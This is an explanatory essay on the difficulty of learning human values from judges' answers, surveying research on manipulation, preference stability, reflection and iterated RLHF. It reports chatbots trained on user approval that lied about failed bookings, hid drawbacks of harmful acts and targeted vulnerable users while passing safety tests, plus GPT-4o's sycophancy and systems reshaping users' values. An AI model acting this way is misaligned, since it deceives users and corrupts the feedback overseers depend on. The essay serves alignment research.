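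Advice fails completely when the system can get people to give any answer by asking questions that all count as honest. More labels won't help, because the system can also steer what people label as manipulative. Armstrong concludes that people then have nothing to teach it, because it already knows any lesson they might offer or knows that it could have got them to teach the opposite. It would have to extrapolate from what it had already learned, with extra caution built in.

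Failure can begin without the remarkable powers of prediction that complete failure requires. People might well label neither version of the disease problem manipulative, yet a system that could predict how people answer each version could choose the one that produced the majority it preferred. The labels for manipulation also train a kind of value model, which would be least reliable for questions unlike those that people had already labelled. A question about half-conscious bears is likely to be one of these.

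### Changing people's values by accident

A system with nothing to gain from a particular answer may still change what people value. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argues that even well-meaning AI systems could do this unintentionally. They might give people so much power so quickly that moral development couldn't keep up. They might offer irresistible pleasures, like stronger versions of today's addictive games and social media. A system trying to find out what someone most wants might instead find a weakness in the person's judgment. If the person asked for a moral argument, it might produce one that was extremely convincing but wrong.

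Another researcher objected to Dai that explicit reasoning has served people well in environments very different from the one humans evolved in. Dai accepts that noticing when intuition and reasoning disagree gives people some protection. But both can be wrong in the same direction, for example when someone badly wants a conclusion to be true, and a confident intuition can override a sound argument. He cites cults and conspiracy theories as cases where human persuaders have already got past this protection. A more capable persuader would probably get past it more often, although we can't estimate how much more often from these examples.

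People may also use their own AI systems to deliberately change other people's values. Dai thinks attackers would have the advantage, because it is easy to check whether a target has adopted the intended view, so a system can learn from its successes. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a good way to measure success at this. Cutting off all outside contact would keep the manipulation out but also stop people from learning and developing morally.

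### Whose judgment counts after people have changed?

We have to decide which version of a person to believe before we can say that a system has corrupted their values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explores this problem with a model in which a person's reward function depends on their current state of mind, which the AI system's actions can change.

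In the main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He would score the first one at −100, but seeing it would turn him into a believer, and believers score each further one at +100. If we add up the scores Bob gives at the time, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. Over any period longer than two steps, the best policy is therefore to convert Bob and keep him converted. If he starts out as a believer and developers train on his initial views, the best policy is again to keep him a believer, and to convert him back if he recovers. Asking him again wouldn't necessarily help, because a converted Bob would say he wants more conspiracy theories.

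Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can fit stories in which the influence looks welcome, such as one about someone who dreads violin lessons and comes to love them. The model alone can't distinguish these cases, so it doesn't establish that the original Bob is right, obvious as that may seem. Developers have to decide which influence is acceptable.

The paper compares eight objectives that a developer might choose:

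| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Makes it worthwhile to convert Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any objection that the person no longer holds |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | What the person's would have been at each moment without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still favour bad influence |
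| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the system leaves their development unchanged | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the current step only | Can still favour quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version that the developers consider correct | Developers have to choose that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that the system could bring about | Often allows only doing nothing |

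ParetoUD permits a policy only if all these versions of the person would rate it at least as highly as having the system do nothing. It then looks for a policy that nobody could improve for one version without making it worse for another. This rule would prevent harm to both versions of Bob, but it would also stop the system from helping either of them.

A system that optimises the initial reward may still change a person's later opinions, even though it ignores them and so has no direct reason to change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

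According to Carroll and colleagues, standard RLHF for language models is closest to the final reward, because judges rate an answer after it has affected them. The hindsight ratings that Liang and colleagues tested have a similar weakness. They remove the benefit of raising false expectations, but a system could still gain by changing what the judge wants before the rating.

Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't remove the problem either. A short planning period rules out slow campaigns of influence, but it leaves out the damage that clickbait does to a user's later trust. A longer period includes that damage, but it also gives the system more time to benefit from changing what the user wants. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases with two reward functions, where the person can't change back. If the person's average real-time reward can be higher after the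 change than under any policy that avoids it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always favour the change.

These deliberately tiny examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that developers know every reward function and how it changes. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because choosing an objective is hard even with perfect knowledge. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends with changing preferences even without a theory of how to do it.

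Letting judges try a novel state makes up for their inexperience, but it can also expose them to the system's influence. After a year of living with forty planned hours a week, a person knows what it is like, but the assistant has spent that year shaping their habits and perhaps what they want from a week. Someone who has never tried it is free of that influence but has little idea what they are judging. If only the system can provide the experience, there may be no judge who is both experienced and independent.

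### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when training rewards a chatbot for pleasing users who can be influenced. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. After each round of conversations, the researchers retrained the chatbot on the ratings and ran another round.

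Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to suggest the trip was a bad idea. In another, users were wondering whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience in the simulation and then rated the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, so more users went ahead. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues worry about, because the chatbot raised its later ratings by changing what happened to the people who gave them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the second setting is unrealistic.

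They also trained a therapy chatbot on user ratings, where only 2% of users gave good ratings when it encouraged them to do harmful things. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

The attempted remedies were disappointing. Adding ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in one experiment, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though safety test scores improved. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

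The users were all simulated, and Williams and colleagues instructed them to reward the harmful replies. The experiment therefore shows what training can do with such ratings, but provides little evidence of how many real people would give them. Several larger models from that period gave similar results, but all of them are now old.

Paid judges have some protection that ordinary users lack. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. Judges lose this protection if they talk to the model at length or if developers build a profile of each judge. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system that learns someone's individual preferences gradually moves them towards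 its own goals. The paper supports this warning with argument rather than an experiment, but it is a good reason to keep judges anonymous.

OpenAI used training on users' approval in an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the update made the model noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

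The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, the company's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results.

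Asking more users the same question would not have helped, because the flattery had produced their approval. The update combined several changes, so OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much the new reward contributed. It also provides no evidence that the model altered anyone's lasting values. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should make empty flattery less rewarding, but Bob would also be satisfied in the long term.

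### How well AI systems persuade people

The best evidence that AI systems can change real people's minds comes from experiments in which researchers told them to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. The researchers measured each change against that of people who had chatted with an AI system about something non-political. They later ran the same test with professional fundraisers:

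| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human debaters had good reason to try hard. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Their effect then rose to 9.7 points, though the improvement could have been due to chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

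The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to a similar reply length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The restriction also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

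Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about elections but less so about training data, because a judge who answers right after talking to the system may return to their old opinion by the following year, while their answer stays in the data.

The results also depend on what researchers count as persuasion. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, took part in 100 formal debates with 20 experienced human debaters and won 51.2% of them. Independent raters decided who had debated better, and nobody measured whether the debates changed anyone's mind.

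Persuasion doesn't seem to require the largest models. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people in the UK, which found that developers could train small, widely available models to be as persuasive as very large ones. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, which covers the same research, cautions that the effects may be smaller in everyday life because people have to be willing to hold long conversations about politics. A judge on a panel may be easier to influence, since developers pay judges to read and answer.

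### From familiar politics to unfamiliar lives

The persuasion experiments used real people, but researchers had told the AI systems to persuade them. Williams and colleagues gave their chatbot no such instruction, but its users were simulated. The updated GPT-4o flattered real users without being told to, but OpenAI can't say exactly what caused the behaviour. Together, these findings make it credible that training on human answers could teach a system to influence those answers. But none of the evidence comes from a system that was trying to change its own future reward, and all of it concerns judgments about ordinary matters rather than states outside all human experience.

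The claim that people would be easier to influence in such a state is an inference, though one result from Hackenburg and colleagues gives it some support. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. A larger lead doesn't establish that less informed people changed their minds more overall. Even the least informed participants had also lived in a country with taxes, schools and hospitals, which is more experience than anyone has of the forty-hour week.

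There are reasons to expect the opposite. People may be warier of strange proposals than familiar ones, and a system that persuades by citing many facts should have fewer to cite about a state that has never existed. The second reason is weaker because inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and judges would have no way to look up claims about a novel state.

Developers can measure some of this influence without knowing the right answer. They could randomly assign judges to read either the system's account of the teddy bears or an independent writer's account of the same facts at the same length, then compare the verdicts. If 60% approve after reading the system's account and 45% after reading the other, the system's presentation has probably raised approval by about 15 percentage points, provided the groups are large enough. Keeping both accounts short would also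 remove the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found in sheer volume. The comparison can't detect earlier influence on both groups, such as from a year of using the same assistant.

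## Testing whether people have a settled answer

Judges can change their answers from one week to the next even when they have the facts, a fair question and no contact with the AI system. The panel's total may not show this, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Developers have to ask the same people the same question again and compare each person's answers to detect the changes.

### The same question on another day

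In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people online which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, three meant to be easy and three meant to divide opinion. The researchers changed the order of the patients and their features so that people would be less likely to recognise a repeated pair. They analysed responses from 19 people in one study and 52 in a second, which described the patients in more detail.

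They measured *response stability*, the share of times a person gives their most common answer when the same question is repeated:

response stability = times the person gave their most common answer / times the person saw the question.

Someone who chooses Patient A on 16 occasions out of 20 has a stability of 80%. The lowest possible score is 50%, but someone who made each choice by tossing a coin would average about 59%, because one side usually comes up more often than the other. Scores in the eighties are therefore closer to chance than a comparison with 50% suggests.

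In the second study, average stability was about 99% on the easy pairs and 86% to 88% on the divisive ones. In one divisive pair, Patient A had an elderly dependent, had waited five years and would gain ten years of life. Patient B had no dependents, had waited three years and would gain twenty. People chose Patient A 53% of the time, a narrow lead given how often individuals changed their answers. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

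Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason. People had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On the pair just described, they also took longer over their unusual answers (14 seconds on average) than over their usual ones (9 seconds). The researchers estimated the weight each person gave to each feature, added up the weights for each patient, and found that people's answers varied more when the two totals were close. Some people may have been indifferent, which can be a settled attitude even though it produces changing answers, but Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients would not be indifferent.

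The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to see whether people's general way of deciding had changed. Models of the same person from two different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. This small gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because each same-person model was fitted to only one session, while the models of different people drew on all their sessions. As a better benchmark, the researchers applied a fixed rule to the same questions with perfect consistency. Models fitted to single sessions of the rule's answers agreed 89% of the time, so people did vary, but less than the comparison with other people suggests.

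Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with eight features per patient and up to five sessions. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the results cover only those 404. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. In two of them, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and they were steadiest on the two pairs with the fewest trade-offs. (One sentence in the paper describes response stability as the share of answers that depart from the usual one, but its formula and results use the definition above.)

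This team also fitted a model to each session and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two models agree on 80% of pairs when chance alone would give 50%, their stability is 0.6. Models from sessions further apart in time were less similar, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Models fitted to only 60 answers would disagree somewhat even if the person had never changed. But that error should not grow with time, so the trend suggests that some people's way of deciding drifted over the two weeks.

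Judgments of ordinary chatbot answers may be no steadier than judgments about kidneys. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Agreement between two occasions is usually lower than response stability, because someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time will match themselves on only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs of occasions. The researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences. This makes the data more consistent, but a developer who did the same in the query-and-retrain loop would discard many of the close questions that the loop was built to find.

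The kidney decisions all concerned familiar things, such as children, waiting lists and years of life, and people typically made them in under ten seconds. The studies therefore don't directly show how stable people's judgments would be in a novel state, or after a month of thought. If difficult trade-offs make answers less stable, answers about the forty-hour week should be less stable than answers about these pairs were. But a judge might also give a stable answer without ever having considered the question, for example by saying no every time out of disgust at the teddy bears.

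### Noise, bias or a change of mind

*Moral Change or Noise?* divides its participants into four groups, according to whether their answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median. Because the researchers split people at the median, the sizes of the groups don't show how common instability is, but the groups changed in different ways:

| Answers | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
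|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on the features they considered most important |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Did the same, but started with more features |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Kept using many features and changed how much each one counted |

People in the top two rows came to rely on fewer features. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, which would make their early answers better evidence of what they value, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better evidence. Their choices would look the same either way. People in the bottom row might have had no formed view, or might have thought each case deserved its own decision. They also answered faster than those in the row above,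 which could mean they thought less. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even over many sessions, can't show why an individual changed.

The difference matters when training a model on the answers. Models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for people in the bottom row than for those in the top row. In three out of four tests, they also became less accurate for the bottom group the further a question came after the ones used for training. Updating the models would help if these people were developing new views, but otherwise it would only fit the models to random variation.

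The order of someone's answers can hold information that response stability leaves out. Suppose one judge approves of the forty-hour week in five sessions and then rejects it in the next five, while another switches back and forth. Both have a stability of 50%. If the first judge were answering by coin toss, a sequence with exactly one switch would occur less than 2% of the time, so something probably changed. But the sequence doesn't show whether the judge thought of a better argument, got tired or heard a frightening story about AI assistants.

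One way to find out whether people have a settled answer is to ask for their reasons. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people who imagined they were on a hospital committee for allocating kidneys. Two of the pairs of patients they discussed came from the earlier study by Boerstler and colleagues, where many people had changed their answers. While giving reasons, four people changed their minds about whether a particular feature should count, two of them about dependents. Another had said a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then began to treat them as a sign of quality of life. One person chose a patient and added that they "wouldn't sleep well after making this decision". Six people were uncertain about their decisions, and some said more information about the patients might change their judgment.

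The researchers interpret these changes as people constructing preferences. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while answering the question instead of drawing on a stable attitude they already had. The person who reconsidered working hours had noticed something relevant that they had missed, and most people would call that an improvement. But a different question from the interviewer might have led them to notice something else and settle on another answer that seemed just as well considered.

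People's explanations of their choices may also be wrong. Wu, whose participants defended chatbot answers they had not chosen, describes an older experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson with four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They explained their choice by differences they thought they saw, and none mentioned the position of the stockings. Explaining an answer may even make people settle on it. In other research that Wu cites, people's voting intentions shifted after researchers secretly reversed the political attitudes they had expressed. An interviewer who asks judges to justify an answer could therefore help create the settled view that the interview was meant to detect.

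### Answers that may not express a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI developers have put great effort into combining people's answers without first checking whether those answers are preferences. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to several political questions poorly predicted their answers to the same questions later. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four categories, each with its own remedy.

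They illustrate the categories with PRISM, the dataset that included the question about South Africa's president. They found 44 cases where the same person had rated an identical reply to an identical message on different occasions, on a 100-point scale, and the ratings differed by at least 15 points:

| Category | Cases | Example from PRISM | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no real preference | 25 | Rated a reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude the answer or give it less weight |
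| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | 14 | Rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the task fails to record what the person thinks | 4 | Rated a reply that only repeated the user's message 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the judges |
| Genuine preference: the person has a real attitude, perhaps not fully formed | 1 | Rated a reply agreeing that insurrection leaders can't be good people 63 and 85 | Train on it, allowing for real differences between people |

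The count can't be used to estimate how many ratings in PRISM are genuine, because the researchers looked only at ratings that had changed. They also had to infer the category of each rating largely from the content of the exchange. The person who gave the greeting three different scores may have had no opinion about it, or may have judged it once for politeness and once for usefulness, in which case the preference was constructed. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that these two categories overlap considerably. The interviews about kidneys suggest that asking people what they were thinking would help to tell the categories apart, although people's explanations can also be wrong.

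A developer might reply that a more elaborate statistical model could handle this without new categories, by estimating a separate error rate for each judge and each question and giving less weight to some answers than others. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference that is reasonable to train on. But they object that a single scale of reliability would treat an answer with no information about values the same as one that is informative only for one wording of the question. Collecting more answers of the first kind would add nothing, while the second kind could be useful if the developers recorded the wording.

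Ghafouri and colleagues also found that inconsistency can push results in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful different prompts are, those who rated similar content more consistently gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. We would not expect purely random errors to produce such a regular pattern. However, someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the difference. If so, removing inconsistent judges would favour strict ones, whether or not they had thought more carefully. The study leaves open whether removing inconsistent judges would improve reward models.

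Judges can be consistent without answering the intended question. One person may understand "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each could repeat their own ratings every week, so asking again would not reveal that they were rating different things. To detect this, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing people about how they understand the terms and testing statistically whether a question works the same way across groups.

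These remedies are harder to apply to a novel state. Few people already have an attitude to semi-sentient teddy bears, so nearly every thoughtful answer would be a constructed preference. The advice to interpret constructed preferences with caution would apply to the whole panel. How developers should apply that caution depends on what they think the answers are evidence of.

### A correct answer that people measure badly

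Some questions have a correct answer that people may judge unreliably. The answer could be a moral fact, or a fact about what a person already values but has trouble reporting. If someone's answer to such a question changes, at least one of their answers was wrong. Developers should retrain on their best estimate of the correct answer, which they can make by asking more people, correcting for known biases and giving more weight to better-informed judges.

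If 101 judges each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a shared bias lowers each judge's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time, and adding more judges will make it worse. Pooling answers therefore helps only with random errors, and a panel with no experience of a novel state may well share misconceptions about it.

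The view fits many of the disagreements that arise in the loop. There is presumably a fact about whether the bears feel pain, even if nobody knows how to find it out. But if people who know everything about Patient A and Patient B still disagree about which to choose, it is less obvious that some fact makes Patient A the right choice. Someone who believes in moral facts will say that such a fact exists, but developers would have no way to check their estimate of it.

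### What people would say after reflection

On another view, the answer is what people would say after ideal reflection, once they had all the relevant information, imagined the possibilities vividly and resolved any inconsistencies in their views. People can then be wrong about their own values even if there are no moral facts independent of them. If this view is right, developers should treat today's answers as early evidence, give more weight to answers reached under better conditions, and expect to revise the value model.

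In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was drawn to this view, argues against relying on it too heavily. He grants that reflection can correct straightforward mistakes. For example, a man who wants his new puppy to be happy would stop wanting this if he learned that it was a simple robot with no feelings. The difficulty begins when people have to resolve conflicts within their own values. If a person's values were stored in their head like the goal in a robot's program, we could check whether reflection had preserved them. Carlsmith assumes that people's values, beliefs and habits are more tangled than that, so reflection partly determines what the values turn out to be.

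Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists without false statements or errors of logic. An altruist who hears about it can't decide whether ideal reflection should include reading it. They might call it brainwashing now, but would say after reading it that it had helped them see the truth. Carlsmith raises the same doubt about a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in it come to regard it as the highest good, and they could be right or merely addicted. The same person may reach different values depending on whether their reflection includes these experiences.

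It is unclear how to choose the right procedure for reflection. If we choose it using people's present attitudes, we may be relying on the very attitudes that reflection was supposed to correct. Using their idealised attitudes would be circular, because we need the procedure to find out what those attitudes are. Carlsmith considers full information the most promising standard that depends on neither, but a fully informed version of a person might need a mind vastly larger than a human one. It might recommend a world that the person couldn't understand, and the person would then have to decide whether to trust that version.

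In the forty-hour week example, one group of judges could study the arguments and then try the assistant for a year, while another group did the reverse. If the two groups ended up with firm but opposite views, the developers couldn't use "what people would say after reflection" to decide which group to believe. Order affects even philosophers' judgments of short trolley problems, so it would be surprising if it never affected the outcome of a year of reflection.

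Reflection can still be useful despite this objection. Some questions may have the same answer by every reasonable route, and people can often agree that one procedure is better than another. In an online discussion of idealised judges, one participant worried that such judges would reason about situations from too great a distance. He mentioned the writer Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding acceptable until he underwent it. Others replied that the judges could seek out experiences they expected to improve their judgment, and could wait until they were ready for them. This answers the worry about distance, but people would still have to choose which experiences to seek and in what order.

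### Whether reflection or gut reaction is the safeguard

In the post that began the same discussion, Wei Dai listed moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms. Another participant thought this was the wrong way round. He said that reflection can lead almost anywhere, and that basic instincts keep it in check. For example, someone might develop a grand theory of society in which killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, but hold back because killing so many people feels wrong.

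Dai answered that people's instincts developed in a narrow range of situations and can't be trusted outside it. He imagined a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures have evolved by accident. Is it acceptable to shut the game down? Does it matter whether the player saves it first, or ever intends to restart it? If two copies contain identical creatures, may the player delete one? Instinct gives little guidance on these questions, and keeping the game running is not automatically the safe choice, because it uses resources that could do good elsewhere.

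Each argument is persuasive about its own example. The instinct against mass killing has a long track record in situations like the theorist's, while the theory has none. Neither instinct nor theory has a track record in the computer game example. Dai later suggested treating quick intuition and slow reasoning as checks on each other. That seems the more useful approach for a panel of judges, even though intuition and reasoning can be wrong in the same direction.

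### No answer until people choose one

A third possibility is that nothing makes either answer correct until people decide. Carlsmith comes close to this when he concludes that people can't forever try to approximate the selves they would become under ideal conditions, and have to create themselves, often here and now. Someone can still be wrong about the facts, or about how to achieve what they want. But after correcting those mistakes, the choice between the remaining options is theirs.

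Retraining then records a decision, so asking more people doesn't bring the developers closer to a hidden answer. It matters more who takes part, whether the choice is their own, and how they can change it later. The panel could vote the other way next year without either vote being a mistake. The value model would need to record who made the decision and which cases they meant it to cover, because a choice about one product is weak evidence of what they would choose about another.

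This view makes the system's influence harder to describe, though no less worrying. If people form their preference during the questioning, an uninfluenceable learning process may have no earlier preference to discover. Like the child whose parents answer independently, the developers could still rely on the verdict of a fixed, independent procedure, but they would have to justify their choice of procedure.

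The judge who approved of the forty-hour week five times and then rejected it five times produced ten labels, which could train three different value models depending on which of the three views is adopted. Someone who believes that there is a correct answer might treat the ten answers as an even split, unless there was reason to trust some of them more. Someone who looks to ideal reflection would want to know which five the judge gave under better conditions. On the last view, the most recent answer could replace the earlier ones, provided that the judge meant it as a decision.

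### Tests that give partial evidence

Developers can start by mixing the difficult question with easy ones and asking them all again several days later. If judges repeat their answers 99% of the time on the easy questions and 86% of the time on the teddy bear question, the difference probably comes from the question rather than from careless judges. Averages over a large panel are more informative than one person's single repeat, since someone answering at random will match their first answer half the time.

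Judges should also be able to say that they have no settled view. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, survey results change dramatically when people can answer "I don't know". Developers can record a judge's quick answer and their considered one, and ask related questions to see whether the judge's position on one predicts their position on another. Wu recommends having judges state their criteria before they choose, which would make it harder to invent criteria afterwards to fit the choice. Another standard test of a genuine preference is whether it predicts what people will do, but nobody can yet observe how people behave in a state that doesn't exist.

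Giving judges more time and information provides a stronger test. Developers could randomly divide the judges into groups and give every group the same material about the forty-hour week, but in different orders and with different independent advisers. They would ask for a verdict at the start, after each stage and again some weeks later. Suppose approval in four groups begins at 30%, 42%, 55% and 68%, and ends between 57% and 61%. In that case, the order of the material had little lasting effect on the overall verdict, and the remaining disagreement may reflect real differences between people. The developers would still need to check that individual answers had settled too.

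Alternatively, each group's answers might become more stable while the groups stay far apart. That would be evidence for Carlsmith's worry, because people would have reached settled answers that depended on the route they took. If individuals in every group kept changing their answers, they might need more time, or the question might have no settled answer. These two explanations would be hard to tell apart in an experiment of any practical length.

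Groups can also converge for bad reasons. They might all lack the same fact or share the same cultural assumptions. They might also get tired and fall back on the same simple rule, as some people in the kidney study may have done when they began relying on fewer features. Developers can test for tiredness by letting judges rest and asking again, and can reduce shared assumptions by recruiting from different cultures. A missing fact is harder to deal with, especially when the fact is how forty planned hours a week would feel after ten years.

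## Retraining on the answers

Developers add the judges' answers to the training data and fit the value model again. This can bring a large improvement. In the planning example, a few reliable answers would rule out r1, and a policy trained on r2 would stop at ten hours. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), commercial developers retrain routinely and update their test prompts and safety policies as they go.

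The experiments on repeated retraining are mostly encouraging, but they use a simulated judge that always gives the same answer to the same question. Real judges may answer differently if the wording changes or after they have spent time with the system.

### Replacing people with a gold reward model

Measuring overoptimisation with real people is expensive because the effects are often small and researchers need many labels at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a *gold reward model*, a large fixed model that stands in for human judges. Theirs had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against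 one of the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is much larger because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, and a small model learning from a large one has a similar difficulty.

The gold score typically rose and then fell, much as r2 does when a policy pursues r1. For reinforcement learning, the results fitted the formula

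gold score = d(α − β log d),

where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β describe how quickly the policy improves at first and how quickly overoptimisation cancels the gains.

Gao and colleagues also used the formula to predict the benefit of retraining. If developers cover the same distance in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is βd log k higher than with a single round. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd, so the gains shrink but never reach zero. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the policy continues from where the previous round left it.

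### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, carried out such a test with small models. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. The gold reward model had 7 billion. Each of the four rounds followed the same steps:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
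2. The gold model chooses the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers combine the new labels with any they are keeping from earlier rounds, and train a new reward model from the same starting network as before.
4. They decide whether to combine the new reward model with earlier ones.
5. They choose a starting point for the policy and train it against the resulting reward for 6,000 steps.

They tested the policy and the reward models on 2,000 other instructions during training, and repeated almost every version eight times with different random seeds. The last three steps each involve a choice about what to carry over from earlier rounds:

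| What to carry over | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The latest round's, a sample from all rounds, or all of them pooled | Pooling gave the highest gold scores |
| Reward models | The latest one, the average of all their scores, the lowest of their scores, or a model with their average parameters | Little difference between the small models. With larger ones, using the average or lowest score came close to pooling the labels |
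| Policy | Start again from the original, continue from the latest, or start between the last round's starting point and its result | Starting again was the most reliable |

Overoptimisation decreased over the rounds. In the first round, policies that moved far from their starting point had negative gold scores. By the fourth, policies that moved just as far had positive scores under all three ways of combining labels, as long as training restarted from the original policy. For most methods the gains faded after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method tested.

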